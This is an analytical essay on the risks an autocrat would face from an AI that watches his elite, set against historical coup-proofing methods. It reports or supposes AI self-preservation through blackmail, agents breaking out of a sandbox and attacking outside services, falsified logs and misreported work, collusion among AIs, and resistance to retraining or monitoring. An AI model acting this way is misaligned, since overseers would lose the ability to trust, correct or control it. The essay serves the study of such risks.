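### A secret and a planned replacement

The experiment closest to the ruler's situation is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025. It gave models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. In some versions, the company had also given the model a goal that its successor would drop, so the threat might have served that goal rather than the model's own survival.

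Critics object that the set-up was contrived. The model learned of the secret and the deadline together in a handful of emails, and it had few ways to prevent its replacement apart from blackmail. But much of this would be normal in a palace. An AI that watches the elite reads compromising messages every day, and there will often be a minister who wants it removed.

The AI would also have a much wider range of options. Blackmailing the ruler would reveal its disloyalty to him, and he controls its power supply. It could more safely delay the minister's letter or raise the minister's suspicion score by a few points. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates how often such an AI would make open threats, and it gives little idea of how often one would act covertly.

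Models may also behave differently because they suspect they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the company's figures for several recent Claude models. In Anthropic's audits, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews each transcript. An AI judge then scores whether the model privately treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The judge found this in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026.

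Anthropic has also tested whether its models cross a boundary to finish a task. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox (a closed test environment) that it had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping the sandbox, and Anthropic counted how often each model used credentials or files outside it.

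| Model | Used something outside the sandbox | Suspicion of a test shaped a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | no figure |
| Opus 5 | no figure | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | no figure |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

Between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, boundary-crossing fell by more than four-fifths, while suspicion of being watched rose by only one percentage point. Better training probably accounts for most of that drop, though some of it may have come from the newer model's suspicion that it was being watched. The comparison is uncertain because the two columns come from different tests, and a model may be more suspicious in one than in the other.

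cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how suspicion changes what Mythos 5.2 does, in either size or direction. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic itself thinks the suspicion makes the model's behaviour in real settings harder to predict. For a ruler, this gap matters more than the low rates. He wants to know what the AI will do when it is sure that the crisis is real.

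### Seven hundred agents and an imagined examiner

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was measuring their hacking skills. This was not a staged test of loyalty, and OpenAI had not meant them to attack anyone outside. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 of the messages and files the agents had exchanged.

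OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep each one isolated. A fault in the test made some of their tasks impossible. While looking for a way to cheat, the agents with those tasks discovered they could leave messages for one another. Roughly 1,200 agents joined in, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents' attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the automated scorer worked. The agents were not after money, and mostly not after the answers. Within hours they had found a general way to produce the result that each task required. But they had read a paper about the test and believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the result honestly. OpenAI had not used such a check, so they could have submitted what they had and received full marks. Instead they spent days trying to make their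 results pass as honest, and broke into another company in the process.

This is strong evidence that an AI may pursue an assigned goal in ways its owner never wanted. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They took part because they thought it would help the others cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. That would trouble a ruler who used several copies of an AI to check one another. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out.

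The evidence that these agents wanted to keep running is much weaker. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, and several crashed their own runs to give the group information. Recruiter agents looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to take such risks. After Hugging Face shut them out, some of the remaining agents assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait. The model of a general who fears losing his post would not fit a guard that gave up its own so easily.

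Still, the project outlasted the agents that started it. The agent that set up the main message board later met another with the same task and a much larger budget, and passed on its notes. That second agent then organised hundreds of others. An AI can therefore keep a plan going for days even if each copy works only briefly, provided it can leave notes.

A ruler would worry most about how the agents treated their own records. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% succeeded in places. Wijk and colleagues found only small attempts at this, though they warn that larger deceptions would have been harder to notice. When the agents explained themselves, they always wanted to fool the automated scorer, not a human, but an autocrat who relied on those records would still be misled.

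A security AI might also imagine an examiner. If it came to believe that the ruler's auditors dismiss any accusation without a confession, it could start producing confessions, even if the auditors would have accepted less and the ruler had never asked for one. The more secretive the ruler was about how he judged its work, the more it would have to guess. This is conjecture, but it requires only that the AI have a strong drive to satisfy whoever seems to be grading it, not that it have any ambition.

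The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how their training had produced this behaviour. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact the report, though the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* describes further incidents in which OpenAI's agents targeted websites of two American government agencies and broke into a service for Ruby programmers and a German coding forum. OpenAI also found more than 50 cases in which agents had posted users' images to photo-sharing sites. The article describes no attempt to take control of an organisation.

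### Persistence and obedience

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over conduct that was milder but closer to an adviser's daily work. Rai reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) that the model strayed outside its tasks and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose what it had done.

One improvement was that the model was less prone to stopping before it finished a task, which OpenAI calls "model laziness", according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still having it push through obstacles.

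An autocrat would face the same trade-off. He wants an AI that keeps investigating when a general's messages look innocent, but an AI that persistent may also open files he had closed to it, including his own. If it then misreports where it looked, he will not learn that it has material on him.

Newer models are not always better in this respect. OpenAI had judged the earlier GPT-6 Astra to be better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope, but the version after Astra was worse. A ruler who replaced a dependable model with a more capable one could lose some of that dependability, and he might not have OpenAI's means of finding out before using the new model.

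### Refusing to help a dictator

Tests have produced more evidence of trained values in AI models than of ambition. Researchers write requests that a dictator or his officials might make and count how often models comply. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) uses 96 such requests, adapted from Andrew Hall's Dictatorship Eval, in eight groups of twelve that cover topics such as military coups, surveillance states and the suppression of opponents.

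*PowerBench* (2026) studies requests to shift power from some people to others. In one example, the chair of a national records commission asks for the best strategy to gain the final say on disputed public facts, which a citizens' assembly now decides. Eighteen of 24 models refused. One request doesn't show how often models refuse in general, but a ruler who could choose among those 24 would have had six that would help.

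Results also depend on how openly the request states its purpose. SocialHarmBench, a set of 585 prompts covering 34 countries, leaves out any request that could plausibly be innocent. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) deliberately includes some, such as a request for a facial-recognition system that works across several cameras, which a shopping centre might also order. A ruler's staff could divide the surveillance of the elite into small jobs, asking one copy of the AI to match faces and another to summarise a calendar, so that no copy would recognise its order as repression.

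Models can also comply with a request but change the content. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested 17 models on requests based on real propaganda campaigns that authoritarian states had aimed at other countries. Most helped at least some of the time. Some invented details that made a claim more harmful than the original, while others produced a milder version. A ruler would notice a refusal immediately, but he might mistake the milder version for obedience. If a security AI softened its reports on dissidents in this way, the effect could be the same as standing aside.

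A dictator would learn little about how a model would behave by asking for its opinions. *AuAu* (2026) compared 17 models from China, Europe, Russia and the United States. All of them agreed substantially with authoritarian statements in questionnaires, but they gave authoritarian answers much less often in realistic tasks. Models from authoritarian countries were no more authoritarian than the rest, so a dictator could not ensure a model's cooperation simply by choosing one from a friendly dictatorship.

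Some models go beyond refusing and report wrongdoing unasked. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) describes two tests of this. SnitchBench measures how often agents contact the authorities or the press after coming across evidence of great harm. WhistleBench also counts unauthorised notes that agents leave in files, and varies the moral framing, the instructions and the tools available.

A security AI in a harsh dictatorship would see evidence of great harm every day. Without an outside connection, it could not contact a foreign newspaper, and the authorities at home would be the very people it wanted to report. It could still warn the intended victims. If it told a minister that he was about to be arrested, it might start a coup, whether it meant to save his life or to gain an ally.

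A ruler could probably weaken this motive more easily than the other three, by removing the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training planned and ran a simulated covert influence campaign more effectively than the previous Opus model. But a model that has stopped refusing cruel orders may still lie about its work or exceed its instructions.

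The same document suggests that behaving well as an employee is different from resisting tyranny. Opus 5.5 did worse than its predecessor in long conversations about tracking and surveillance. When Anthropic tested it as an agent without the extra safeguards used in released products, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Yet Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that it has the best score to date on the company's main alignment audit, and that it is much less likely than recent models to overstep its limits or take actions that are hard to reverse. An autocrat might find that combination attractive, because he wants an AI that stays within the limits he sets.

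### What a "low" risk rating covers

Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Opus 5.5 as "low". It had already raised its rating to that level because of events like those of July, so the rating is easier to reconcile with them than it seems. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still recorded a "very low" alignment risk for its most capable generally available model. By 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had raised the level to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

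Outsiders have partly supported the rating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk remains low for Mythos 5.2, but thinks small changes in such assessments come down to "vibes". METR reviewed the reasoning behind the August rating, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's own report.

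A ruler could rely on only one of the two main parts of the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The report first claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. These claims are about the models themselves, so they would probably also hold for a stolen copy until somebody retrained it. The report also claims that the company would probably prevent catastrophic harm from some kinds of misalignment through monitoring, sandboxes, protection of the weights and software that blocks dangerous actions. A sheltered AI would no longer be subject to those safeguards.

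The rating also concerns catastrophes. An AI that let generals overthrow one dictator might not count as one, so the risk to a particular ruler could be much higher than "low" without contradicting Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that models may have faults that appear only in certain contexts and are harder to find than it expects. Years of service to an autocrat, with daily access to his rivals' secrets, would be such a context. Developers' tests are far shorter. Anthropic has added longer tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents to its audit, but none of the systems in these tests and incidents had held such a post.

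### Stolen models and escaped ones

How much of this evidence applies to a sheltered AI depends on how the state acquired it. Thieves would choose a model for its abilities, so a stolen model should be about as likely to be misaligned as others of its kind. But if an AI left its developer on its own initiative, the escape is evidence about its aims.

A ruler should not apply a developer's rating for its ordinary models to one that has escaped, because misaligned systems may be more common among those that escape. Suppose that 1,000 out of 100,000 AI systems are misaligned in a way that makes them try to escape, and that a tenth of those succeed. Suppose also that one in a thousand of the other 99,000 escapes by accident or while pursuing some task. Then 100 misaligned systems and 99 others escape, so about half of the escaped systems are misaligned in this way, compared with 1% of all the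 systems. These numbers are invented, and a different escape rate would change the result a great deal.

The 2026 incidents show why the autocrat should not assume the worst either. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment to pass a test. A government that had ended up with one of them might have found that the agent had no plan for the state and would keep working at its impossible task. An AI that had sought out a government and asked for protection, as in Shulman's scenario, would be much more worrying, because bargaining for its own servers would suggest that it had a use for them.

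The ruler would also alter the model, removing its refusals, rewarding it for every plot it found and threatening to replace it when it found none. This would weaken the values that might have restrained it and give it stronger reasons to deceive him. A model that had been fairly safe under its developer's control could become dangerous to him through his attempts to make it loyal.

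## Do the methods that check human guards work on an AI?

An autocrat who cannot be sure he has made his AI loyal can fall back on coup-proofing, which rulers developed for guards they did not trust. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) examines how the governments of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected themselves from their armies. Plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half succeeded. Yet Hafez al-Asad, who seized Syria in 1970, and Saddam Hussein, who became president of Iraq in 1979, were still in power when Quinlivan wrote, despite military defeats. All three governments gave the posts that matter most in a coup to relatives, tribesmen or members of a favoured sect. They also created armed forces and security agencies that watched one another, trained their regular officers well, and funded all of this.

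The survival of three regimes does not prove that these methods worked, even on human guards. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which uses data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, argues that sophisticated coup-proofing ends runs of repeated coups and keeps rulers in office longer, but that the general risk of a coup stays high.

### Rival armed forces

Quinlivan argues that a parallel army must be close to the palace, willing to fight, and armed heavily enough that plotters must plan to defeat it, but it does not have to be able to win a civil war. It should also answer to the ruler through a separate chain of command. Saudi Arabia stationed its regular army near the borders and garrisoned its National Guard, which recruits from tribes that fought for the kingdom's founder, between the army and the capital.

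In Syria, one such force threatened to seize power, and others stopped it. When Asad fell ill in late 1983, he began to suspect that his brother Rifaat wanted to replace him. Rifaat commanded the Defence Companies, a parallel army that Asad had created and that was now the largest force in Damascus. Asad brought in the Special Forces and part of an armoured division to reinforce the Republican Guard, and the two sides confronted each other for more than a month. Rifaat gave way after meeting with his brother. He went into exile, and Asad cut the Defence Companies down to an ordinary division.

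A ruler who relies on a parallel army may soon need protection from it. Iraq's Republican Guard had roughly one brigade in 1980 and grew to 28 during the war with Iran, far too many for Saddam to fill with men from his home region. After the Gulf War he formed the Special Republican Guard, whose job included protecting the core of the regime from the ordinary Republican Guard.

The best statistical evidence on counterbalancing comes from Erica De Bruin, a political scientist who used more than 2,200 sources to record the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years. De Bruin (2021) explains in *6+1 Questions* that many earlier studies looked mainly at rulers who had counterbalanced and survived, so they could not tell whether counterbalancing was why those rulers survived. De Bruin (2018) found in *Preventing Coups d’état* that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance,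 but that these rulers do not face fewer attempts. Creating a new force even raises the odds of an attempt in the following year.

According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, the added danger of a coup comes from new militias and new intelligence services. De Bruin found no significant effect for presidential guards or militarised police, although Ghana's Kwame Nkrumah had created a presidential guard before his officers overthrew him in 1966. She could not rule out that rulers create new forces because they already expect a coup. Armed counterweights also make it more likely that an attempted coup will turn into a civil war.

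An AI that watches the elite would be a new intelligence service, so installing one might provoke the ruler's human officers in the same way. This is an inference from human agencies, but it fits the earlier example of guards who rebel when they learn that machines will replace them.

### Would rival AIs report one another?

A ruler with two AIs could have each check the other's work. This should catch some honest mistakes if the systems make different ones. Suppose each AI misses one plotter in ten. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss a given plotter 1% of the time. If half of each system's misses have a common cause, such as similar training data, both will miss him about 5% of the time. Two copies of one model that read the same files might both miss him almost 10% of the time, so the second copy would add very little.

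It is harder to say whether one AI would report another's betrayal, but research on human counterweights helps. De Bruin studied 16 coup attempts, 12 of which failed, and concluded that counterweights work mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, and less by making it harder for plotters to coordinate. Members of a presidential guard, for example, expect a new government to disband them, because the deposed ruler could use them to return to power. The plotters can promise to keep the guard, but its members have little reason to believe them.

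A ruler therefore needs to know whether AIs could believe one another's promises. Suppose an AI keeps its place, which is worth 30 to it, if it reports its rival. If it joins the rival in a coup instead, they have a 0.8 chance of success and each will receive half of a prize worth 100. Joining is then worth 0.8 × 50 = 40 if the partner is certain to keep its word, but only 20 if there is an even chance that the partner will erase it afterwards. The AI should join only if it is more than 75% confident that its partner will keep its word. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how confident two AIs could be in each other.

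In AI Futures Project's fictional scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the American government orders two companies' AIs to test each other for a week. One of them, Agent-4, is secretly working against its makers. It has already altered its own logs, and it points out whatever looks suspicious in the other AI, Elara-3. Elara-3 is loyal and correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned, but human scientists find the results ambiguous. The president still decides that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned and has it shut down.

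The same method fails in China, where government hackers have stolen a copy of Agent-4 and a company has its own AI, Deep-1, study the copy. Deep-1 is also misaligned. It evades the company's monitoring and starts working with Agent-4. Agent-4 later persuades more than a dozen governments to run it, and the three AIs eventually agree to divide up outer space. Elara-3 tells the White House about this agreement, but the other two AIs tell their hosts only about a public arms-control treaty.

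According to the author's notes on the scenario, the two misaligned AIs would each prefer to cooperate for a while and then seize power alone. They keep cooperating because neither can manage without the other. This suggests that giving AIs different jobs might make them more likely to conspire against a ruler. An AI that reads everyone's messages and another that controls the palace drones could depose him together, though neither could do so alone. If both did the same job, each could replace the other, and each would have something to gain by informing on its rival.

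The scenario is conjecture, and its author is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks the events move a bit too fast and turn out a bit too well. But there is some evidence that AIs may help one another without making a deal. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents joined an attack partly to help their peers cheat.

A ruler who shelters one stolen model may not have a comparable second model to check it. His best counterweight might be his human secret police. Its officers would probably lose their posts if the AI took control, so they would have the same motive to resist that De Bruin found in human counterweights. They would also need a way to reach him without going through the AI. Asad let only three or four people, all security chiefs, telephone him directly. That arrangement would protect a modern ruler only if the AI did not run the telephones.

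### One secret police or several

Rivalry matters even more among security services than among armies. Quinlivan points out that a security service can bring down a ruler by failing to act, whereas an army endangers him by acting against him. In June 1973, Iraq's sole security chief, Nazim Kzar, almost succeeded in a coup despite poor organisation and little political support. Having learned the danger of a single chief, the regime created several agencies with overlapping duties. Quinlivan compares the result to a market in which several sellers compete for one buyer, which gives each agency a reason to stay loyal and active.

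Greitens argues in *Dictators and their Secret Police* that the competition makes security agencies worse at containing popular unrest. Protection against coups calls for several separate agencies that recruit from a narrow part of society, while protection against unrest calls for one coordinated agency with members from all parts of it. An autocrat cannot have the best of both, which she calls the "coercive dilemma", so he chooses according to which threat he fears more when he takes power.

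Divided agencies collect worse intelligence about the public, and their members have social and material incentives to use more violence. A unified agency can find opponents early and deal with them individually. East Germany's Stasi, the best-known example of a unified agency, had one member for every 67 people, counting informants, while Iraq under Saddam had one for every 5,090. Under Chile's military government, several agencies worked without central coordination from 1973 until 1977, when a single agency took over.

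Feaver, Brooks and colleagues (2019), in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 26*, praise Greitens's book but question how stark the choice is. Risa Brooks notes that Egypt's Hosni Mubarak prevented coups for three decades through a bargain with the army, without dividing his forces. Some communist governments in Eastern Europe had centralised forces and relied on the party to monitor them closely. Greitens might answer that these rulers did not fear coups much, but Brooks thinks they may have felt safe because their methods worked. Joseph Wright adds that almost all of Greitens's cases were dictatorships that became democracies peacefully, which is unusual.

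A ruler could try to escape Greitens's dilemma by keeping several agencies that recruit separately and having an AI combine their reports. He would get the intelligence of a unified service, and the agencies still could not easily conspire. However, the AI would be the only member of the system that saw everything, which would put it in an even better position than Kzar's.

The ruler could instead divide the AI's work among several systems. Suppose that exposing a plot takes two clues, and that each clue is equally likely to reach any of four AIs. If the AIs share nothing, the two clues will reach different AIs three times in four, and the ruler will miss those plots. He can avoid this by giving every AI all the files. This overlap costs less with software than with human agencies, which each need their own informants and offices. But every AI would then know enough to choose which plots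 to report, and the ruler would be relying entirely on rivalry among the AIs to keep them from hiding any.

A united leadership may be able to control a single agency more safely than one man can. Pierskalla, discussing Thomson's book on communist secret police, writes that elite cohesion explains why some regimes built huge agencies and others did not. After Stalin's death, the leaders of East Germany and Romania kept and expanded their secret police, while several neighbouring governments fell into turmoil. With an AI, the equivalent would be for all members of the leadership to receive its reports and compare them. That would suit a stable ruling party better than an autocrat who bought the AI to watch his own colleagues.

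### Less able servants and narrower duties

In Egorov and Sonin's model, rulers have a reason to prefer mediocre advisers, since an able one can tell which plots will succeed. An autocrat could similarly make himself safer from his AI by choosing a weaker one, perhaps an older model that his engineers understand, but it would protect him less well from his officers. In the earlier example of 100 officers, two of them plotters, the system caught 90% of plotters. If a weaker system made as many false accusations but caught only 60%, the chance that at least one of the two plotters escaped would rise from 19% to 64%.

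A weaker AI would still be useful for clerical work, such as matching faces or tracing payments, but less useful against a foreign enemy with better systems. In McMahon and Slantchev's account, a ruler can deal with this problem by hiring the ablest general and limiting his resources. An AI's resources would include chips, which are easier to count than loyalty is to judge. *AGI and Lock-in* estimates that eight advanced chips could do the work of one human watcher. At that rate, following 500 people around the clock would take 4,000 chips. A ruler who supplied only 400 could have the AI watch 50 people at a time, chosen at random. It would miss a lot, but officers wouldn't know when it was watching them.

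Withholding information might protect the ruler more than withholding chips. An AI can judge a plot's chances best if it knows both what the plotters intend and how the palace will defend itself. The ruler could let it read his generals' messages but tell it nothing about his own guards. The AI would then have more trouble judging which plots were worth letting through. But it also could not warn him of a coup by those guards, like the one that overthrew Niger's president.

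Some autocrats have found that skill can make officers less dangerous. Quinlivan observes that coup-proofed regimes try to break down officers' loyalty to one another while improving their technical training. A well-trained officer wants overwhelming force before he moves against a parallel army, so he tries to recruit more units. Each additional unit means more messages and more people who might reveal the plot. An AI might also decline a plot that it calculated would fail, but greater skill would not force it to recruit more accomplices and might let it succeed with fewer.

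### Outsiders, relatives and accomplices

Rulers have often recruited guards from far away because such men have no local families or parties to favour. The nearest precedent for a sheltered AI is the mamluks, slave soldiers whom Muslim rulers bought young, trained and usually freed. Al-Salih Ayyub, sultan of Egypt from 1240, built a regiment of them, mostly Kipchak Turks from the steppes north of the Black Sea. They had no kin in Egypt and owed him their careers.

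Al-Salih's mamluk regiment stayed loyal to him until he died in November 1249, during a French invasion. His son Turanshah succeeded him and favoured his own followers over the regiment, and on 2 May 1250 its members killed him. Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517. When a sultan tried to leave the throne to his son, another powerful mamluk usually took it.

The mamluks' dependence on al-Salih did not make them loyal to his heir, who seemed likely to replace them. McMahon and Slantchev's theory would also predict danger at that moment, because the mamluks had just helped defeat the enemy that made a coup risky. They had arrived as outsiders, but years in the same barracks had given them strong ties to one another.

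A sheltered AI would depend on its host even more than a mamluk did, because it would need electricity and chips as well as protection from anyone who wanted to destroy it. But any ruler of the country could provide these, so it would depend on the state rather than on a particular ruler. It would be most dangerous when an heir or a new minister planned to replace it. The mamluks had ties that their rulers had not expected, and an AI might have them too, with other copies of itself. An important difference is that the mamluks were armed, while an AI that only watched would need someone else to kill the ruler.

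The opposite approach is to recruit relatives and members of a favoured group, but the ruler soon runs short of them. Quinlivan calculates that a community needs more than 70,000 members to supply 10,000 soldiers aged 20 to 39, even if every man of that age serves. Saddam had to recruit outside his circle when he expanded the Republican Guard. An AI has no family or sect, so this method has no direct equivalent. A ruler who found a loyal AI could avoid the shortage by copying it as often as his chips allowed, but copies of a disloyal AI would probably be disloyal too.

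A ruler can also tie guards to him by involving them in his crimes. Iraqi secret policemen knew that they could not change sides. A journalist reported that none of the 300 policemen and guards defending one prison survived after Kurdish rebels captured it. The ruler could try this with an AI by letting the elite know that the AI had chosen which of their colleagues to arrest. In the earlier example of a strong outside threat, the AI did better by standing aside as long as it had more than a 0.6 chance of keeping its place under the next ruler. If the officers hated the AI enough to destroy it, that chance might fall below 0.6, and the AI would then do better by staying loyal. The method would fail if the AI did not care about being kept running, or if a successor valued its files more than he disliked its past. The method would also give the officers another reason to rebel.

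### Rewards, rotation and purges

Money is the simplest way to keep officers content. Saudi Arabia and Iraq could pay for their extra forces out of oil revenue, and Asad gave the Defence Companies new tanks before most of the army got them. But Albrecht and Eibl (2018) argue that the best way to prevent a coup depends on whether senior officers or lower-ranking combat officers are plotting it. In the Middle East and North Africa, high military spending seems to deter senior officers from attempting coups, while junior officers attempt fewer coups where governments spend more on social programmes.

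A ruler who wanted to reward an AI would first have to know what it valued. If it wanted more chips or wider access, he could provide them, but they would also make it more powerful. Paying a general well is safer in this respect, because a bigger house does not help him seize power. The ruler might instead promise to store the AI's weights permanently, which would cost little and give it no new power. But the promise would work only if the AI believed him, and it would know from his messages how he had kept his promises to others.

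A bonus gives an officer something he already wants, while a reward in training changes how an AI tends to behave. The AI may come to serve the ruler better, or it may only learn what earns a high score, and the ruler could not tell which from the score alone.

Rotation prevents officers from building a following. Saddam constantly reshuffled his security agencies and moved men he suspected out of important posts. An AI is much easier to rotate, because an engineer can wipe its memory or start a fresh copy overnight, and no colleagues will protest. But the fresh copy has the same aims as the old one. It also lacks the old copy's record of who used to meet whom, and keeping that record was part of the reason for installing the AI. If the old copy could leave notes in the files it worked on, as OpenAI's agents did for one another, the new copy might continue the old one's plans.

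Purges are riskier than rotation because the victims may act first. Within a month of becoming president, Saddam began a massive purge of his party and its ruling council. Wright, in the roundtable on Greitens's book, stresses that security services anticipate attempts to constrain them and respond. An AI that read the ruler's messages would have early warning of a plan to replace it. The ruler would have to plan in person with people he trusted, away from any device the AI could monitor.

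Once he was ready, the autocrat could stop every copy of the AI in his data centre at the same moment. Saddam lacked this advantage, because officers in distant garrisons have time to react. Replacing the AI would be harder. Reinstalling the same weights would bring back the same AI, so he would need a different model, just as a dictator who shoots a general appoints a different man. A ruler who stole his only advanced model may not have another.

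The autocrat could retrain the model instead. If this changed its aims, it would be more thorough than any purge of people, because it would remove the disloyalty and keep the skills. But if retraining changed only how the AI behaved when it thought it was being checked, he would be left with a disloyal AI that was harder to catch. In AI Futures Project's scenario, which is also fiction, American officials conclude that a misaligned model of that ability could probably protect its aims from retraining. The earlier experiments on planted backdoors did show, however, that training can hide bad behaviour without removing it.

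The ruler can also threaten to switch the AI off. In the same scenario, Agent-4 reassures the governments it approaches that they can switch it off if it stops serving their country, but they would first have to notice that it had stopped. Switching it off would also leave the ruler without his best source of warnings, perhaps while a plot was under way, and his officers might use the opportunity to move against him. The more human informants he has dismissed, the more switching off the AI would endanger him, and the less believable his threat would be. He can make it more believable by keeping enough of his old secret police to survive for a few weeks without the AI.

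### The methods compared

The evidence in the table's second column is about human guards and comes from history, statistics or formal models. Nobody has tested these methods on an AI that serves a ruler, so the third column contains inferences, and the last column gives the basis for each.

| Method | Evidence on people | Likely transfer to an AI | Basis of the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival forces | Coups fail more often but are no rarer, and new forces may provoke them | Partial: different AIs could catch each other's mistakes but might conspire; human rivals look more dependable | De Bruin's account of why soldiers resist; a fictional scenario |
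| Several security agencies | Harder for one chief to seize power, but worse intelligence about the public; scholars dispute whether division is necessary | Partial: files are easy to share, but each AI then knows enough to betray the ruler | Human agencies; invented figures |
| Less able servants | A formal model favours them; Iraqi careers give some evidence against it | Good, but the ruler misses more plots | Invented figures |
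| Narrower duties and fewer resources | A formal model supports limits on resources | Good, but the AI cannot warn about what it does not see | Models of generals and advisers |
| Outsiders | Al-Salih's mamluks served him and killed his heir | Weak: the AI needs a host, but any ruler could be one | One historical case |
| Relatives and favoured groups | Helped to protect the Saudi, Iraqi and Syrian regimes | None, though a loyal AI could be copied | The nature of software |
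| Shared guilt | Iraqi secret policemen could not safely change sides | Uncertain: works only if the AI wants to keep running and a successor would destroy it | Invented figures |
| Pay | Military spending seems to restrain senior officers more than junior ones | Uncertain: nobody knows what the AI values, and some rewards would strengthen it | Comparison with salaries |
| Rotation | Saddam used it constantly, but its separate effect is unclear | Weak: easy to carry out, but the aims stay the same | The nature of software; notes left by agents in July 2026 |
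| Purges | Remove rivals but may provoke them first | Uncertain: needs a different model or retraining that really changes the AI's aims | Experiments on planted backdoors; a fictional scenario |
| Threat to switch it off | No close human equivalent | Weaker the more the ruler relies on the AI | Reasoning about his alternatives |
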